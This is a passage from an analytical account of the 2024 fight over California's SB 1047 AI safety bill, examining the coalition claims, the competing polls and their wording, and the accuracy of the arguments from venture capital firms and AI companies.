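On the day of the veto the sponsors issued a joint press release, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). It contained their own tally of the coalition:

| Group | Sponsors' figure |
|---|---|
| Academic researchers | Over 70 |
| Employees of frontier AI companies | More than 120 |
| Youth leaders | More than 100 |
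| Artists, mostly from Hollywood | More than 180 |
| Calls to the governor's office in September | Over 4,000 supporters |
| Signatures on a petition run by the advocacy group Accountable Tech | Over 7,000 |

They also named the unions and startups, NOW, the Latino Community Foundation and the parents' organisation ParentsTogether. They said Musk and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had praised the bill. Of Anthropic, they reported only that it considered the bill good on balance.

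Elsewhere the list counted supporters more loosely. Earlier coverage of the letter shows that the employee figure included people who had left their companies. The sponsors also counted the California legislature and 77 percent of the state's voters as coalition members, although some legislators in both houses had voted against the bill and the voters had only answered a poll question.

The number of artists backing the bill had grown from about 125 to more than 180 in five days, so it was still gaining support in Hollywood when Newsom vetoed it.

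The campaign organised the calls through a web page called *Join the SB 1047 coalition*, which gave supporters the governor's telephone number, told them which keys to press and supplied a script. The script asked callers to name their town and praised Newsom's record on climate change and same-sex marriage. The page also offered a ready-made post for X and a sample message for the governor's website. It gave no template for formal letters, because varied letters would count for more. Organisations could sign a joint letter through a form.

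Such methods are normal in lobbying, and people who read from a script may still believe what they say. Four thousand callers in a month is about 140 a day, enough for the governor's staff to notice, but few compared with the membership of the organisations on the list. SAG-AFTRA alone had 160,000 members. The sponsors had won over the leaders of large organisations in a few weeks, but had not yet persuaded many of the members to call.

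## Opinion polls commissioned by both sides

The sponsors' claim that 77 percent of California voters supported SB 1047 came from a May 2024 poll of 800 people, commissioned by the CAIS Action Fund. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) gives the question and the results. In August, the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, paid for its own poll. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported that 28 percent of likely voters supported SB 1047 and 46 percent opposed it.

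The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a polling and advocacy group that favours AI regulation, ran four more polls. It wrote the questions for the last one with Dean Ball, the policy researcher who opposed the bill. Economic Security Project Action, the parent organisation of Economic Security California Action, paid the polling firm YouGov for a national survey.

| Sponsor | Pollster | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Gist of the question | Support–oppose |
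|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS Action Fund | David Binder Research | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | Safety tests and safeguards; no case against | 77% support |
| AIPI | AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | Safety tests and liability; both sides' arguments | 59–20 |
| AIPI | AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | Safety tests and liability; both sides' arguments | 65–25 |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Bold Decision | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | New agency, fines for startups, companies leaving; no case in favour | 28–46 |
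| AIPI | AIPI | Late August | Californians | Safety tests and liability; both sides' arguments | 70% support |
| Economic Security Project Action | YouGov | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Almost the same as Binder's | 78–12; sign 80, reject 20 |
| AIPI and Dean Ball | AIPI | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | Safety plans, audits, a state board and lawsuits; both sides' arguments | 62–25 |

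AIPI finished its early-August interviews four days before Bold Decision began. Both pollsters questioned about 1,000 Californians online, with margins of error of 5 points or less, yet AIPI found 65 percent support for the bill and Bold Decision found 28 percent. Opinion can't have moved that far in a week, so nearly all of the gap must have come from differences in their questions.

### What the sponsors asked

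Binder's interviewers described a proposal to make companies test the most powerful new AI systems before release. If the tests showed that a system could help someone shut down the power grid, disrupt the financial system or create biological weapons, the company would have to add reasonable safeguards. The attorney general could hold the company accountable if it did not.

The poll question fairly summarised the bill's main duty, but it left out the new state office and the fines, and gave no argument against the bill. Few people would object to testing a product that might shut down the power grid. Even among Republicans, 73 percent were in favour, compared with 82 percent of Democrats.

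Support rose to 82 percent after respondents heard more about the bill's provisions. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* cited this higher figure in August and attributed it only to "recent polling", although the organisation's lobbying arm had commissioned the survey. Binder also found that 66 percent of voters did not trust AI companies to pay enough attention to safety, while 25 percent did. That result is probably more reliable, since it didn't depend on a description of a bill.

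YouGov's September poll gave a national sample almost the same description of the bill. Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) shows that 78 percent supported the bill, 12 percent opposed it and 10 percent were unsure. YouGov then asked whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, without offering "not sure" as an option, and 80 percent chose "sign it". Economic Security Project Action used the 80 percent figure in its headline, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), and Fortune (2024) cited the poll when it covered the veto.

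The second question is less favourable to the bill than the headline suggests. From the first question to the second, support rose 2 points and opposition rose 8. If nobody else changed sides, previously unsure respondents chose rejection by about four to one.

### AIPI's polls in July and August

AIPI wrote that it wanted to "both gauge and shape public opinion". It had already worked with Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, on the survey reported in AIPI's *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*. But AIPI's questions on SB 1047 were more balanced than the sponsors' own.

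The July question, printed in AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), described safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, then gave each side's case. Supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons. Opponents feared that the bill would harm innovation, create red tape, push companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest. The statement that opponents also "say that supporters of the bill are fear mongering" probably hurt the opponents, because it is more an insult than an argument.

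Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) reported that 59 percent of respondents supported the bill, 20 percent opposed it and 22 percent were unsure. It called this "broad and overwhelming support", which overstates a 59 percent majority. Among Republicans, 44 percent supported the bill and 33 percent opposed it.

The poll also asked about each of the bill's provisions. Respondents were most certain about those with an obvious purpose. For example, 74 percent supported safety measures for advanced models and 5 percent opposed them. For the Frontier Model Division, 53 percent were in support, 13 percent were opposed, and a third had no opinion.

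AIPI's press release, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, misreported some of the results. It overstated support for compulsory testing, giving the 73 percent figure for emergency shutdown instead of the 67 percent in the detailed tables from AIPI (2024). It also understated tech workers' support for liability for catastrophic harm, giving 60 percent instead of the 73 percent in the tables.

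Support in AIPI's polls rose from 59 to 65 and then to 70 percent. The first increase was within the margins of error, but the full 11-point rise was probably too large to be due to chance. Opposition also grew between July and early August, from 20 to 25 percent, as fewer people said they were unsure.

### The Chamber's question

Before it mentioned SB 1047, Bold Decision told respondents that experts expected AI to bring $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million new jobs to California within five years. The state had only about 18 million jobs at the time. The pollster then asked how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, and 80 percent said very or somewhat important. In the next question, respondents read that SB 1047 might drive jobs and investment away.

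The table compares that question with the one that AIPI and Ball wrote a month later.

| Part of the question | Chamber of Commerce | AIPI and Ball |
|---|---|---|
| What the bill does | A new agency would "determine how AI models can be developed" | Developers would adopt safety protocols, conduct audits and certify compliance |
| Who must comply | "small startup companies" | "developers of large AI models" |
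| The state's role | "orders from state bureaucrats" | A new board would regulate the models |
| Penalties | "tens of millions of dollars in fines" | The attorney general could bring "civil actions for violations" |
| Case against | Companies might leave, "taking investment and jobs away from California" | Power in the industry might become concentrated, especially if open-source AI suffered |
| Case in favour | None | Models might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons |
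| Final words | "Given everything you just read", support or oppose "a proposal like SB 1047"? | Support or oppose "this bill"? |

Some of the Chamber's wording had a basis in the bill. The July text, current when Bold Decision did its interviews, would have created a new state office and allowed fines of $10 million or more. But developers would have written their own safety plans, and the fines were for breaking the bill's rules, not for ignoring an official's orders.

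The phrase "small startup companies" was the most misleading, because few respondents would have called a startup small if it could afford to train or fine-tune a model on the scale the bill covered.

The question was also out of date by the time the Chamber used it, because the August amendments removed the new agency from the bill three days after the last interviews. The Chamber was still promoting the result when the Assembly voted on 28 August.

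The journalist Garrison Lovely reported in The American Prospect that the Chamber got the poll into Politico's California newsletter just before that vote but did not at first publish the questions. It added the full results later that day. Denise Davis, speaking for the Chamber, told Lovely that the question came directly from the language of the bill and highlighted the financial penalties. Her explanation does not address the question's suggestion that small startups would pay those penalties.

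Wiener called Bold Decision's question the most manipulative "push poll question" he had ever seen and said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Strictly, a push poll is a campaign call disguised as a survey, meant to spread a message to as many voters as possible. Bold Decision interviewed an ordinary sample and published its method, so this was a real poll with a badly slanted question. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told Lovely it was surprising that opposition reached only 46 percent after such a question.

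AIPI's July question had included most of the Chamber's economic case, and respondents still favored the bill by 39 points. The Chamber's respondents read about an agency, fines and departing companies, but not about the danger the bill was meant to prevent. Rosenblatt's summary also said that voters expressed "great concern" about the bill's effect on innovation and jobs. None of the five published questions asked about that concern, which instead appeared in the wording respondents were given to read.

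### The joint poll

Opponents dismissed the favourable polls as biased because groups sympathetic to the bill had paid for or run them, according to an opinion article in The Guardian. Daniel Colson, AIPI's director, responded by writing a new questionnaire with Ball. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported 62 percent in support and 25 percent opposed. Majorities of Democrats (68 percent), independents (58 percent) and Republicans (53 percent) supported the bill.

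This poll is the best evidence of what Californians thought of SB 1047. A supporter and an opponent agreed on the wording before either knew the result, so neither could easily blame the question afterwards. A serious opponent chose the case against the bill, and the wording no longer included the accusation of fear mongering. AIPI also polled likely voters after the legislature had passed the bill, when the text was final.

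Ball's involvement barely changed the headline result, which was close to AIPI's in early August. It made more difference when AIPI asked which side's arguments people found more convincing. In July and August, only 16 percent sided with the opponents. Ball's version of the arguments added that laws should deal with present harms and leave long-term risks to the national government. With that version, 28 percent sided with the opponents and 54 percent with the supporters.

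Another question listed supporters and critics of the bill. The supporters listed were the majority of the legislature, the Los Angeles Times, Hinton, Bengio, Musk and the service employees' union. The critics were Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, and unnamed academic groups, civil society organisations, startups and investors. Of those polled, 48 percent sided with the supporters and 33 percent with the critics.

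The bill's lead fell from 37 points to 26 and then to 15 as the questions gave more weight to the opponents' case. The last drop came mostly from Democrats, among whom the supporters' lead fell from 37 points to 18, while it hardly moved among Republicans. The names in the question may well be the reason, since Pelosi and Breed are prominent Democrats and Musk had endorsed Trump. But the same question also changed the arguments to include burdensome rules and harm to startups, and the two effects cannot be separated. The list of critics also left out Google, Meta and OpenAI. Naming them would probably have helped the bill, because many voters distrusted AI companies.

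Respondents also had to choose which of two worries about AI concerned them more. Fifty-four percent chose malicious use, and 31 percent chose power ending up with large technology companies and closed models. The question directly tested the open-source argument against the bill. Most respondents chose the other worry, though almost a third of voters is a substantial minority for such a specialised concern.

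The joint poll and the Chamber's used different questions on whether the state should act, and their results appear to conflict. In the joint poll, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34 percent wanted only the federal government to regulate AI. The Chamber asked where AI policy was "best addressed", and 51 percent chose the federal level against 25 percent for the state. A voter could consistently prefer federal policy and still want California to lead if Congress did not act, and Amodei's August letter had combined much the same views. The joint poll's question is closer to the decision Newsom faced, since the Chamber's shows which government people would ideally choose.

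The joint poll had some ordinary weaknesses. AIPI conducted it only in English, whereas Binder had also interviewed in Spanish. Respondents read the supporters' case last, just before answering, which may have helped their side slightly.

A larger problem is that most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047. The Chamber found that 87 percent of likely voters had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, but that doesn't mean they were following a bill in Sacramento. The joint poll measured what people thought after reading a paragraph about the bill. Some would have soon forgotten their answer, and others might have changed it after a month of television advertisements. The headline question also didn't measure how much people cared about the bill or whether it would affect their vote.

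### What voters thought of Anthropic's changes

In early August, while Anthropic was asking the legislature to narrow the bill, AIPI asked voters about several of the changes. AIPI's *Poll*, the press release, reported that they rejected all of them:

| Issue | Keep or strengthen the rule | Side with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Overall strictness | 55% | 23% |
| Enforcement before harm occurs | 69% | 17% |
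| Broad whistleblower protection | 69% | 17% |
| Frontier Model Division | 56% | 16% |
| No redactions in published safety plans | 51% | 25% |

Colson called this an "undeniable public mandate" for the unamended bill, but the poll questions can't support that claim. On enforcement, AIPI described Anthropic as wanting companies to be liable only after a catastrophe, although Anthropic's proposal kept some enforcement before any harm occurred. Some of the 69 percent might have accepted Anthropic's actual proposal.

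The question on redactions matched the real choice less closely. The July text did not require developers to publish their safety plans at all, so Anthropic's proposal to publish redacted versions would have let the public see more than the text AIPI was defending. A respondent who opposed redactions was choosing openness and could easily have preferred Anthropic's version.

Still, the answers on enforcement and whistleblowers are lopsided enough to suggest that voters want the state to step in before a disaster and want employees to be able to report dangers without much restriction. Both views fit the distrust of AI companies that Binder found. The answers are weak evidence of what voters think about whether fines should depend on harm or whether contractors need a complaints channel. More than a quarter of respondents had no view on the Frontier Model Division even after hearing arguments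 about it, and the rest had only just learned that it might be created.

The joint poll is a further reason for doubt. It found that 62 percent still supported the bill, even though the legislature had by then removed the proposed Division and restricted the fines, contrary to the public preferences AIPI had reported. Most respondents were probably judging the idea of a safety law for powerful AI, which the amendments had left intact.

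### Whether popularity gave Newsom a reason to sign

In AIPI's July poll, 52 percent thought Newsom should sign the bill if it passed, 14 percent wanted a veto, and 34 percent didn't know. The polls at least contradict one opponent's claim, quoted in The Guardian, that "literally no one wants this". Astral Codex Ten, which backed SB 1047, called the average Californian the bill's most important supporter.

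A governor has more to fear from voters who would punish him for a decision than from those who only disagree with it. AIPI's July poll came closest to measuring this when it asked how people would react if their state representative supported SB 1047. About 38 percent said they would be more likely to vote for that representative, 16 percent said less likely, and 47 percent said it would make no difference. The net gain of 22 points, enough to decide almost any contested seat, probably overstates the bill's effect on votes. Respondents had just answered a dozen questions about the bill, which made it seem far more important than it would in a voting booth, and people are poor judges of what will change their votes.

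The Latino Community Foundation (2024), which supported the bill, reported an even larger effect from a poll of 902 voters. Eight in ten Latino voters said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported regulating AI to make it "safe, secure, and trustworthy", a position few candidates would be likely to oppose. The same voters named the cost of living, housing and jobs as the most important issues facing the country. AIPI acknowledged in its press releases that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics".

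Newsom was also in his second and last term, so California's voters could not remove him over a veto. If he had national ambitions, YouGov's nationwide figures were more relevant, which may be why Economic Security Project Action paid for a national poll on a state bill. But YouGov's question included no opposing arguments, and voters would have heard some from a rival candidate.

AIPI tried to put more pressure on Newsom in August by announcing that voters would blame him if he vetoed the bill and an AI catastrophe followed. They might have, but a catastrophe might never happen, or might happen only after he had left politics. The polls showed that he could sign SB 1047 without angering most voters, but they gave him little reason to think that a veto would hurt him much politically.

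## The venture capital campaign and the accuracy of its claims

The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024. Two weeks later, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) released a podcast episode about the bill. In a short introduction to the episode, *California's Senate Bill 1047*, Midha and Harris (2024) wrote that the bill "wasn't garnering much attention" before the vote and asked listeners to spread the word.

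The firm, which managed more than $35 billion, had a good deal at stake because it had invested in nearly 100 companies developing AI, some of which made open-weight models. Anjney Midha, one of its partners, urged people to call their Assembly member, ask for a no vote and post about the bill on Twitter, where he thought legislators paid attention. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an edited transcript of the podcast published on 19 June, Midha (2024) also made several of the claims that the two sides argued about all summer.

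Y Combinator (YC), a startup accelerator that funds and advises very young companies, joined in the same week. It wrote to the chairs of two Assembly committees that the bill could "threaten the vibrancy of California's technology economy and undermine competition", according to Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). About 140 startups signed the letter. The technology blog Geek News Central (2024), quoting Politico, noted that this was YC's first public position on the bill and that about half of the companies YC supported worked on AI. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that the signatories included health care and finance firms. Such firms probably used AI models more often than they trained large ones.

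By early July a16z also had a campaign website, and the AI Alliance, a group of companies and university laboratories, had published its own statement against the bill. From the New World, a newsletter that opposed SB 1047, called all of this a backlash against a bill that it said would "intentionally destroy" startups and open-source AI. NVCA (2024), the venture capital industry's trade body, warned Assemblymember Wicks of "severe unintended consequences" in an August letter. a16z also hired a lobbyist close to Newsom.

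Part of the campaign was about the supporters' motives. Fortune reported that Garry Tan, YC's chief executive, responded to a list of supporting groups with ties to effective altruism by writing "EA just doing EA things". After the veto, Martin Casado, an a16z partner and one of the bill's loudest opponents, said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate on regulation. Brice (2024) called the firm's campaign a "winning crusade" in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*.

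### The exchange of letters

Wiener (2024) replied to both firms on 1 July, accusing them of "highly inflammatory distortions", including the claims that developers would go to prison for failing to foresee harm and that the bill would effectively ban open-source releases. He said YC was among the first he had approached, in 2023, and that he was still waiting for detailed proposals from either firm. Midha had described startups and investors as "blindsided", which was probably true of many founders, but YC had known about the plan for months.

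Jaikumar Ramaswamy (2024), the chief legal officer of a16z, replied on 2 August. He rejected the charge of fearmongering and raised seven objections, citing the bill's text. He also argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it burdened interstate commerce far more than it benefited California. He offered no alternative wording, although Wiener had asked for it. Anthropic had sent the legislature a list of fifteen proposed changes ten days earlier.

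The bill's wording changed several times during the campaign, so each claim has to be compared with the version current at the time.

| Subject | 5 June | 3 July | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for safety plans | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Lying in a compliance certificate | Perjury | Perjury | Civil liability |
| What a developer must be able to shut down | Copies held by the developer or a computing cluster, except under standard open licences | "A covered model", and derivatives the developer controls | Models and derivatives the developer controls |
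| Fine-tuning that shifts responsibility to the fine-tuner | More than 25% of the original computing power | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million |

### Whether developers had to prove that a model was safe

Midha told a16z's audience that developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for the dangerous purposes listed in the bill. He said this was impossible because nobody can prove a negative.

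The 5 June text from the California Legislature required "reasonable assurance", which "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", rather than such proof. A developer that could not give this assurance lost an exemption but could still train the model with precautions, unless an unreasonable risk remained.

The claim would have been closer to the truth in April, when a developer seeking the exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. Midha may have had that wording in mind. But the $100 million minimum also comes up in the transcript, and the drafters added it in the same round of amendments as the sentence about certainty.

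By August a16z had changed its argument. Ramaswamy quoted the bill's sentence about certainty and complained that it defined reasonable assurance only by what it was not. This was a fair criticism of a vague standard, and it contradicted Midha's claim that the bill demanded proof.

Other critics kept saying the bill required proof. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) called the confidence it required "virtually impossible" to reach. *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), a review of opponents' claims published by the Washington think tank Brookings, pointed out that when the researchers wrote, the bill required only reasonable assurance. The Caltech critics still had a point about the science, because it is hard to discover everything a large model can do, and the methods for doing so were immature.

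Brookings thought this misreading had probably contributed to the August change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". It can't have been the only reason, because Anthropic had read the original standard correctly and still objected that nobody yet knew enough to apply it.

### Whether developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse

YC falsely claimed that AI developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The bill required a company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so a wrong prediction about a model would not qualify. As Wiener put it, "Good faith mistakes are not perjury". The programmers who built the model would not have signed the certificate.

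The introduction to Midha's transcript described the rule more accurately, as one under which developers could be jailed for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new state office. Later in the transcript, Midha spoke of criminal liability for developers "when downstream users do something bad", which the bill did not impose.

Ramaswamy conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury, but objected that officers would have to certify the nature and size of the harms their model might cause, and the risk that their safety plan would fail to prevent them. Because these are matters of judgement, he expected officers to fear prosecution for leaving out some remote disaster. He predicted that their lawyers would advise them to list every conceivable risk, and that the state would learn little from the certificates. He cited research on company accounts in which, beyond a certain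 point, more disclosure led analysts to make worse decisions.

The prediction about padded certificates is plausible. The fear of prosecution was less well founded, because a perjury charge would have required proof that the officer knew a statement was false. Brookings noted that perjury convictions are rare but that some critics worried about an ambitious prosecutor. The August amendments replaced perjury with ordinary civil liability for lying to the government, which Brookings thought might make little difference.

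Ramaswamy was also wrong to write that developers would have to certify the risks of products before selling them. The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) approved in June required the first certificate within 30 days after a model's release.

### Whether the shutdown rule would end open-weight AI

The opponents' best argument from the bill's text concerned the "kill switch", the duty to be able to shut a model down. Wiener wrote on 1 July that this duty applied only to models in the developer's control and that recent amendments had made this "crystal clear", but the amendments had made it less clear.

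The Assembly committee's shorter definition kept that limit for derivatives but not for "a covered model" itself. Ramaswamy concluded that a developer had to be able to shut down every covered model, wherever it was.

The text also supported Wiener's reading, because it counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative. Brookings judged the wording ambiguous. The committee had meant to reassure open-source programmers, but its amendment gave their allies a new reason to worry. The Legislature added the missing words, "controlled by a developer", in the final text.

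Ramaswamy's other objections to the rule were weaker. He compared a kill switch to a back door that hackers could use. That would be a danger if developers had to build the switch into the model, but a company could shut a model down by turning off its own servers. He also argued that companies would need a kill switch in every model because they couldn't know before training whether the bill would cover it, but a company planning to spend $100 million on computing power would know that in advance.

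The best-known academic to make the shutdown argument was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford University computer scientist. In an August article for Fortune, she wrote that the kill switch would "devastate the open-source community". Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, called this false and reported that Li had not disclosed that a16z was an investor in her new $1 billion AI company. Readers should have known about the investment, but it doesn't show whether she was right. The July wording of the shutdown rule gave her some basis for concern.

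Li also claimed, without such a basis, that the bill would harm "budding coders and entrepreneurs" by making them "predict every possible use of their model". Budding coders do not train models costing $100 million, and the bill did not require even large companies to predict every use. Because of Li's reputation, both claims spread further than a venture capital firm could have spread them, and several members of Congress repeated similar ones.

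Lovely accused a16z of lying. He pointed to November 2023, when the firm told President Biden that researchers had "resolved" the problem of understanding how AI models work internally. Casado later retracted the claim. The record shows that the firm was careless with facts and slow to correct them, but Lovely had no evidence of what its partners privately believed about SB 1047.

### Whether startups would bear the cost

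Wiener said the bill did not apply to startups because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Midha answered that nobody could say what that cost included, and asked whether it covered data, researchers' salaries, or earlier training runs. The June text had already settled most of this by counting only computing power, at average cloud prices, though it was less clear whether failed earlier runs counted.

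Midha also predicted that better training methods would soon bring many more models under the bill, because smaller models would match the abilities of one trained with 10^26 operations. He was right about the old performance clause, but the 5 June text had already dropped it. Under the new text, a company that found a cheaper way to train an equally good model was less likely to fall under the bill.

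The firm also compared SB 1047 with export controls from the 1990s, which within a few years had come to classify ordinary computers as supercomputers. The interviewer in Midha's transcript suggested that the bill's limits would have caught an Apple Macintosh G4. But the export rules limited a machine's operations per second, while SB 1047 counted the total operations used to train a model. Ramaswamy gave the speed of an iPhone 14 as 15.8 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the phone would need about 200,000 years to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

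His claim that even early-stage AI startups "routinely" spent more than $100 million on training was also poorly supported. He cited startups that had raised more than that from investors, but a company that raises $100 million does not spend it all on computing power for one model. Wiener was also too categorical, since a few young companies did have that much money, and Musk's xAI, founded only in 2023, might soon have been covered by the bill.

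a16z was partly right about fine-tuning. Ramaswamy wrote that the bill applied to it "regardless of training costs", and until August the text did indeed set no minimum cost. The threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, worth about $30 million, was far more than most startups could spend but also far less than the $100 million in Wiener's letter.

Ramaswamy then went much further, claiming that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. He based this on the bill's definition of a derivative, which included copies with small changes. But most of the bill's duties applied to a "developer", and only someone who trained a covered model, or fine-tuned one with enough computing power, counted as a developer. A startup that adapted Meta's model for customer service would have made a derivative without becoming a developer.

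He made a similar mistake when he counted the models the bill would affect. He wrote that at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations and that the number of covered models would probably triple within a year. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The three models had used that much computation in their original training, for which the threshold was 10^26 operations, so the bill covered none of them.

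The growth rate he cited was more useful. If the computing power used in training grew 4.1 times a year, a developer that had used 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model would pass 10^26 in about ten months. The bill would therefore have applied fairly soon, first to the largest developers.

### Errors in Wiener's letter

Wiener also misdescribed his bill on a more important point than the kill switch. He wrote that the attorney general could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. But the bill's text as of 1 July let the state fine a company that had harmed nobody. This power became Anthropic's main objection three weeks later. Ramaswamy listed the fines in his reply but did not point out the mistake.

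In response to the warning that companies would leave California, Wiener wrote that moving away would not help, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. This was better as policy than as a reading of the text. Ramaswamy replied that the bill contained no such condition and that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders. A court might well have applied the bill to a Texas company selling its model to Californians, but the drafters could have removed the doubt with one sentence.

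Ramaswamy's other evidence on relocation was weak. He listed technology companies that had moved their headquarters or built large offices elsewhere, and noted that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. Neither fact concerned AI regulation. His better example was Apple and Meta, which had recently held back AI products from the European Union because of its rules. This suggested companies might also withhold a model from California, although many of their employees and customers were there.

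Each side was partly right about whether the bill created new liability. Wiener pointed out that people could already sue any developer, large or small, whose carelessness had injured them. Ramaswamy answered that software contracts usually prevent customers from suing for purely financial losses. This is true of customers, but the victims of an attack on a power grid would have no contract with the AI company. His claim that the bill added something new was stronger, since existing law did not require safety plans or let the attorney general seek penalties of up to 30 percent of a model's computing cost.

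Ramaswamy also warned that competitors could use public records requests to obtain confidential information from the audits. The bill's final text exempted the safety plans and the auditors' reports from such requests.

### The case against the bill without the exaggerations

Critics who read the bill correctly still had good reasons to oppose it. The most serious was its effect on companies such as Meta, which lose control of their models once they publish the parameters. Brookings reported that people could strip the safeguards from the best open-weight models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer might therefore be unable to put lasting safeguards on a new model with dangerous abilities, and a jury could decide that publishing the model was unreasonable.

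According to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, the original developer also remained responsible for cheaply fine-tuned versions of its model. Midha compared the rule to holding carmakers liable for accidents in cars that their owners had modified. The comparison exaggerated developers' liability, because a developer that had taken reasonable care would not be at fault. But before releasing a model, Meta would have had to judge what thousands of strangers might do to it over several years.

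A developer's cautious legal department might decide to keep its model private. Startups that relied on free models would then have to pay a company such as OpenAI for access or use a weaker model. Wiener's $100 million threshold exempted these startups from the bill but did not protect them from this indirect harm.

Supporters could reply that negligence law already created much of this risk, and that a model able to help someone kill thousands of people should not be available for download. That is persuasive for a model with known dangerous abilities. The question is harder when a model is probably harmless but its developer can't be sure. Whether the bill's benefits justified its harm to open-weight AI depends on how often legal caution would have kept such models private. Nobody could measure this in 2024, because the bill did not yet cover any existing model.

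Another objection was that the law should regulate what people do with AI, not the models themselves. Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer" and tougher action against criminals who misused AI. Ramaswamy added that federal law already prohibited biological weapons and large cyberattacks. The argument has some force because the same model can help a doctor or a poisoner, and its developer often doesn't know which of them is using it. Ball had made a similar argument in his debate with Calvin.

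This approach is weak because it depends on deterrence. Someone willing to release a deadly virus already risks life in prison, so a further penalty for using AI will hardly matter. If a model acts destructively on its own, there may be no criminal to punish. Only the developer can test the model before anybody uses it. a16z later moved away from the idea of no liability at all, writing in a guide to AI liability that the law should not give wrongdoers immunity, but that penalties should be proportionate and should not fall on people who were not mainly responsible for the harm.

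The complaint about vagueness was also partly justified. YC claimed that courts might apply the bill to Google's search algorithm or to "even pedestrian software". The bill's definition of AI was broad enough to include such software, but its thresholds for computing power and cost excluded ordinary programs. Terms such as "reasonable assurance" and "unreasonable risk" were a bigger problem. A company could calculate whether its model met the thresholds, but it had no accepted standards for judging whether its safety tests were good enough. Wiener invited both firms to suggest clearer language. The final text adopted a standard that courts had used for centuries, though they had never applied it to a danger of this kind.

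a16z was right, finally, that the July text did little for open-source developers. Wiener cited a new advisory committee as a benefit to them. It could recommend tax credits, but the legislature would have had to pass those separately. Ramaswamy feared that the committee would impose extra rules on open models. The June text gave less reason for alarm, since the guidelines it described were for models that could not cause critical harm.

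### Whether the bill imposed too little liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objected instead that the bill's liability was too weak. SB 1047 gave the victims of an AI disaster no new right to sue under its safety rules, which only the attorney general could enforce. After the August amendments, a developer mainly had to take reasonable care, and Brookings noted that negligence law already required this.

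Under that standard, a company that takes every reasonable precaution owes nothing if its model causes a catastrophe anyway. Suppose a careful company expects a profit of $50 million from releasing a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, twice the profit. The company still gains by releasing the model, because other people would bear the loss unless a court found the remaining risk unreasonable. Strict liability, under which care is no defence, would give the company a reason to hold the model back if it or its insurer could afford the damages.

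Brookings also thought the August amendments had greatly weakened the bill's protections. Like some news reports, it overstated the change, writing that the attorney general could now sue only when critical harm had occurred or was imminent.

Strict liability would have strengthened a16z's best argument. A company that sells access to a model can raise its prices to pay for insurance, but one that gives its model away would have to cover the same risk without any income from the people who download it.

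## Opposition from AI companies, business associations and members of Congress

Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Microsoft said it had no position. The companies gave different reasons, partly because the bill would have affected their businesses differently.

Meta gave its Llama models away, and by August people had downloaded them more than 300 million times, The Markup reported. It therefore had more reason than its rivals to fear duties that covered copies other people had downloaded. In June its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, sent Wiener a five-page letter. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, he wrote that no benchmarks existed for the safety tests the bill required, and that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations" on open-source developers. Meta had never before publicly opposed a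 state's attempt to regulate AI. Wiener replied that his bill did not cover startups or ban open-source releases, but he did not address Sherman's point about benchmarks.

Google sold access to its best models but did not release their parameters. It warned legislators that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing AI, The Markup reported.

Microsoft also sent legislators a long letter, but it told KQED that it had not taken a position (*California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*). It preferred a federal law and would keep working with Wiener. Microsoft and OpenAI both belonged to BSA, a software trade association that sent its own letter about the bill in June. That letter described a framework BSA's members had helped develop to reduce bias in AI systems, a different problem from the catastrophes that concerned Wiener.

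### OpenAI's argument for federal rules

OpenAI (2024) announced its opposition to the bill on 21 August, the day Amodei sent Newsom his cautiously favourable letter. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, thanked Wiener's staff for several months of discussion. He said OpenAI supported the aim of developing frontier models safely, but he objected to a state making the rules.

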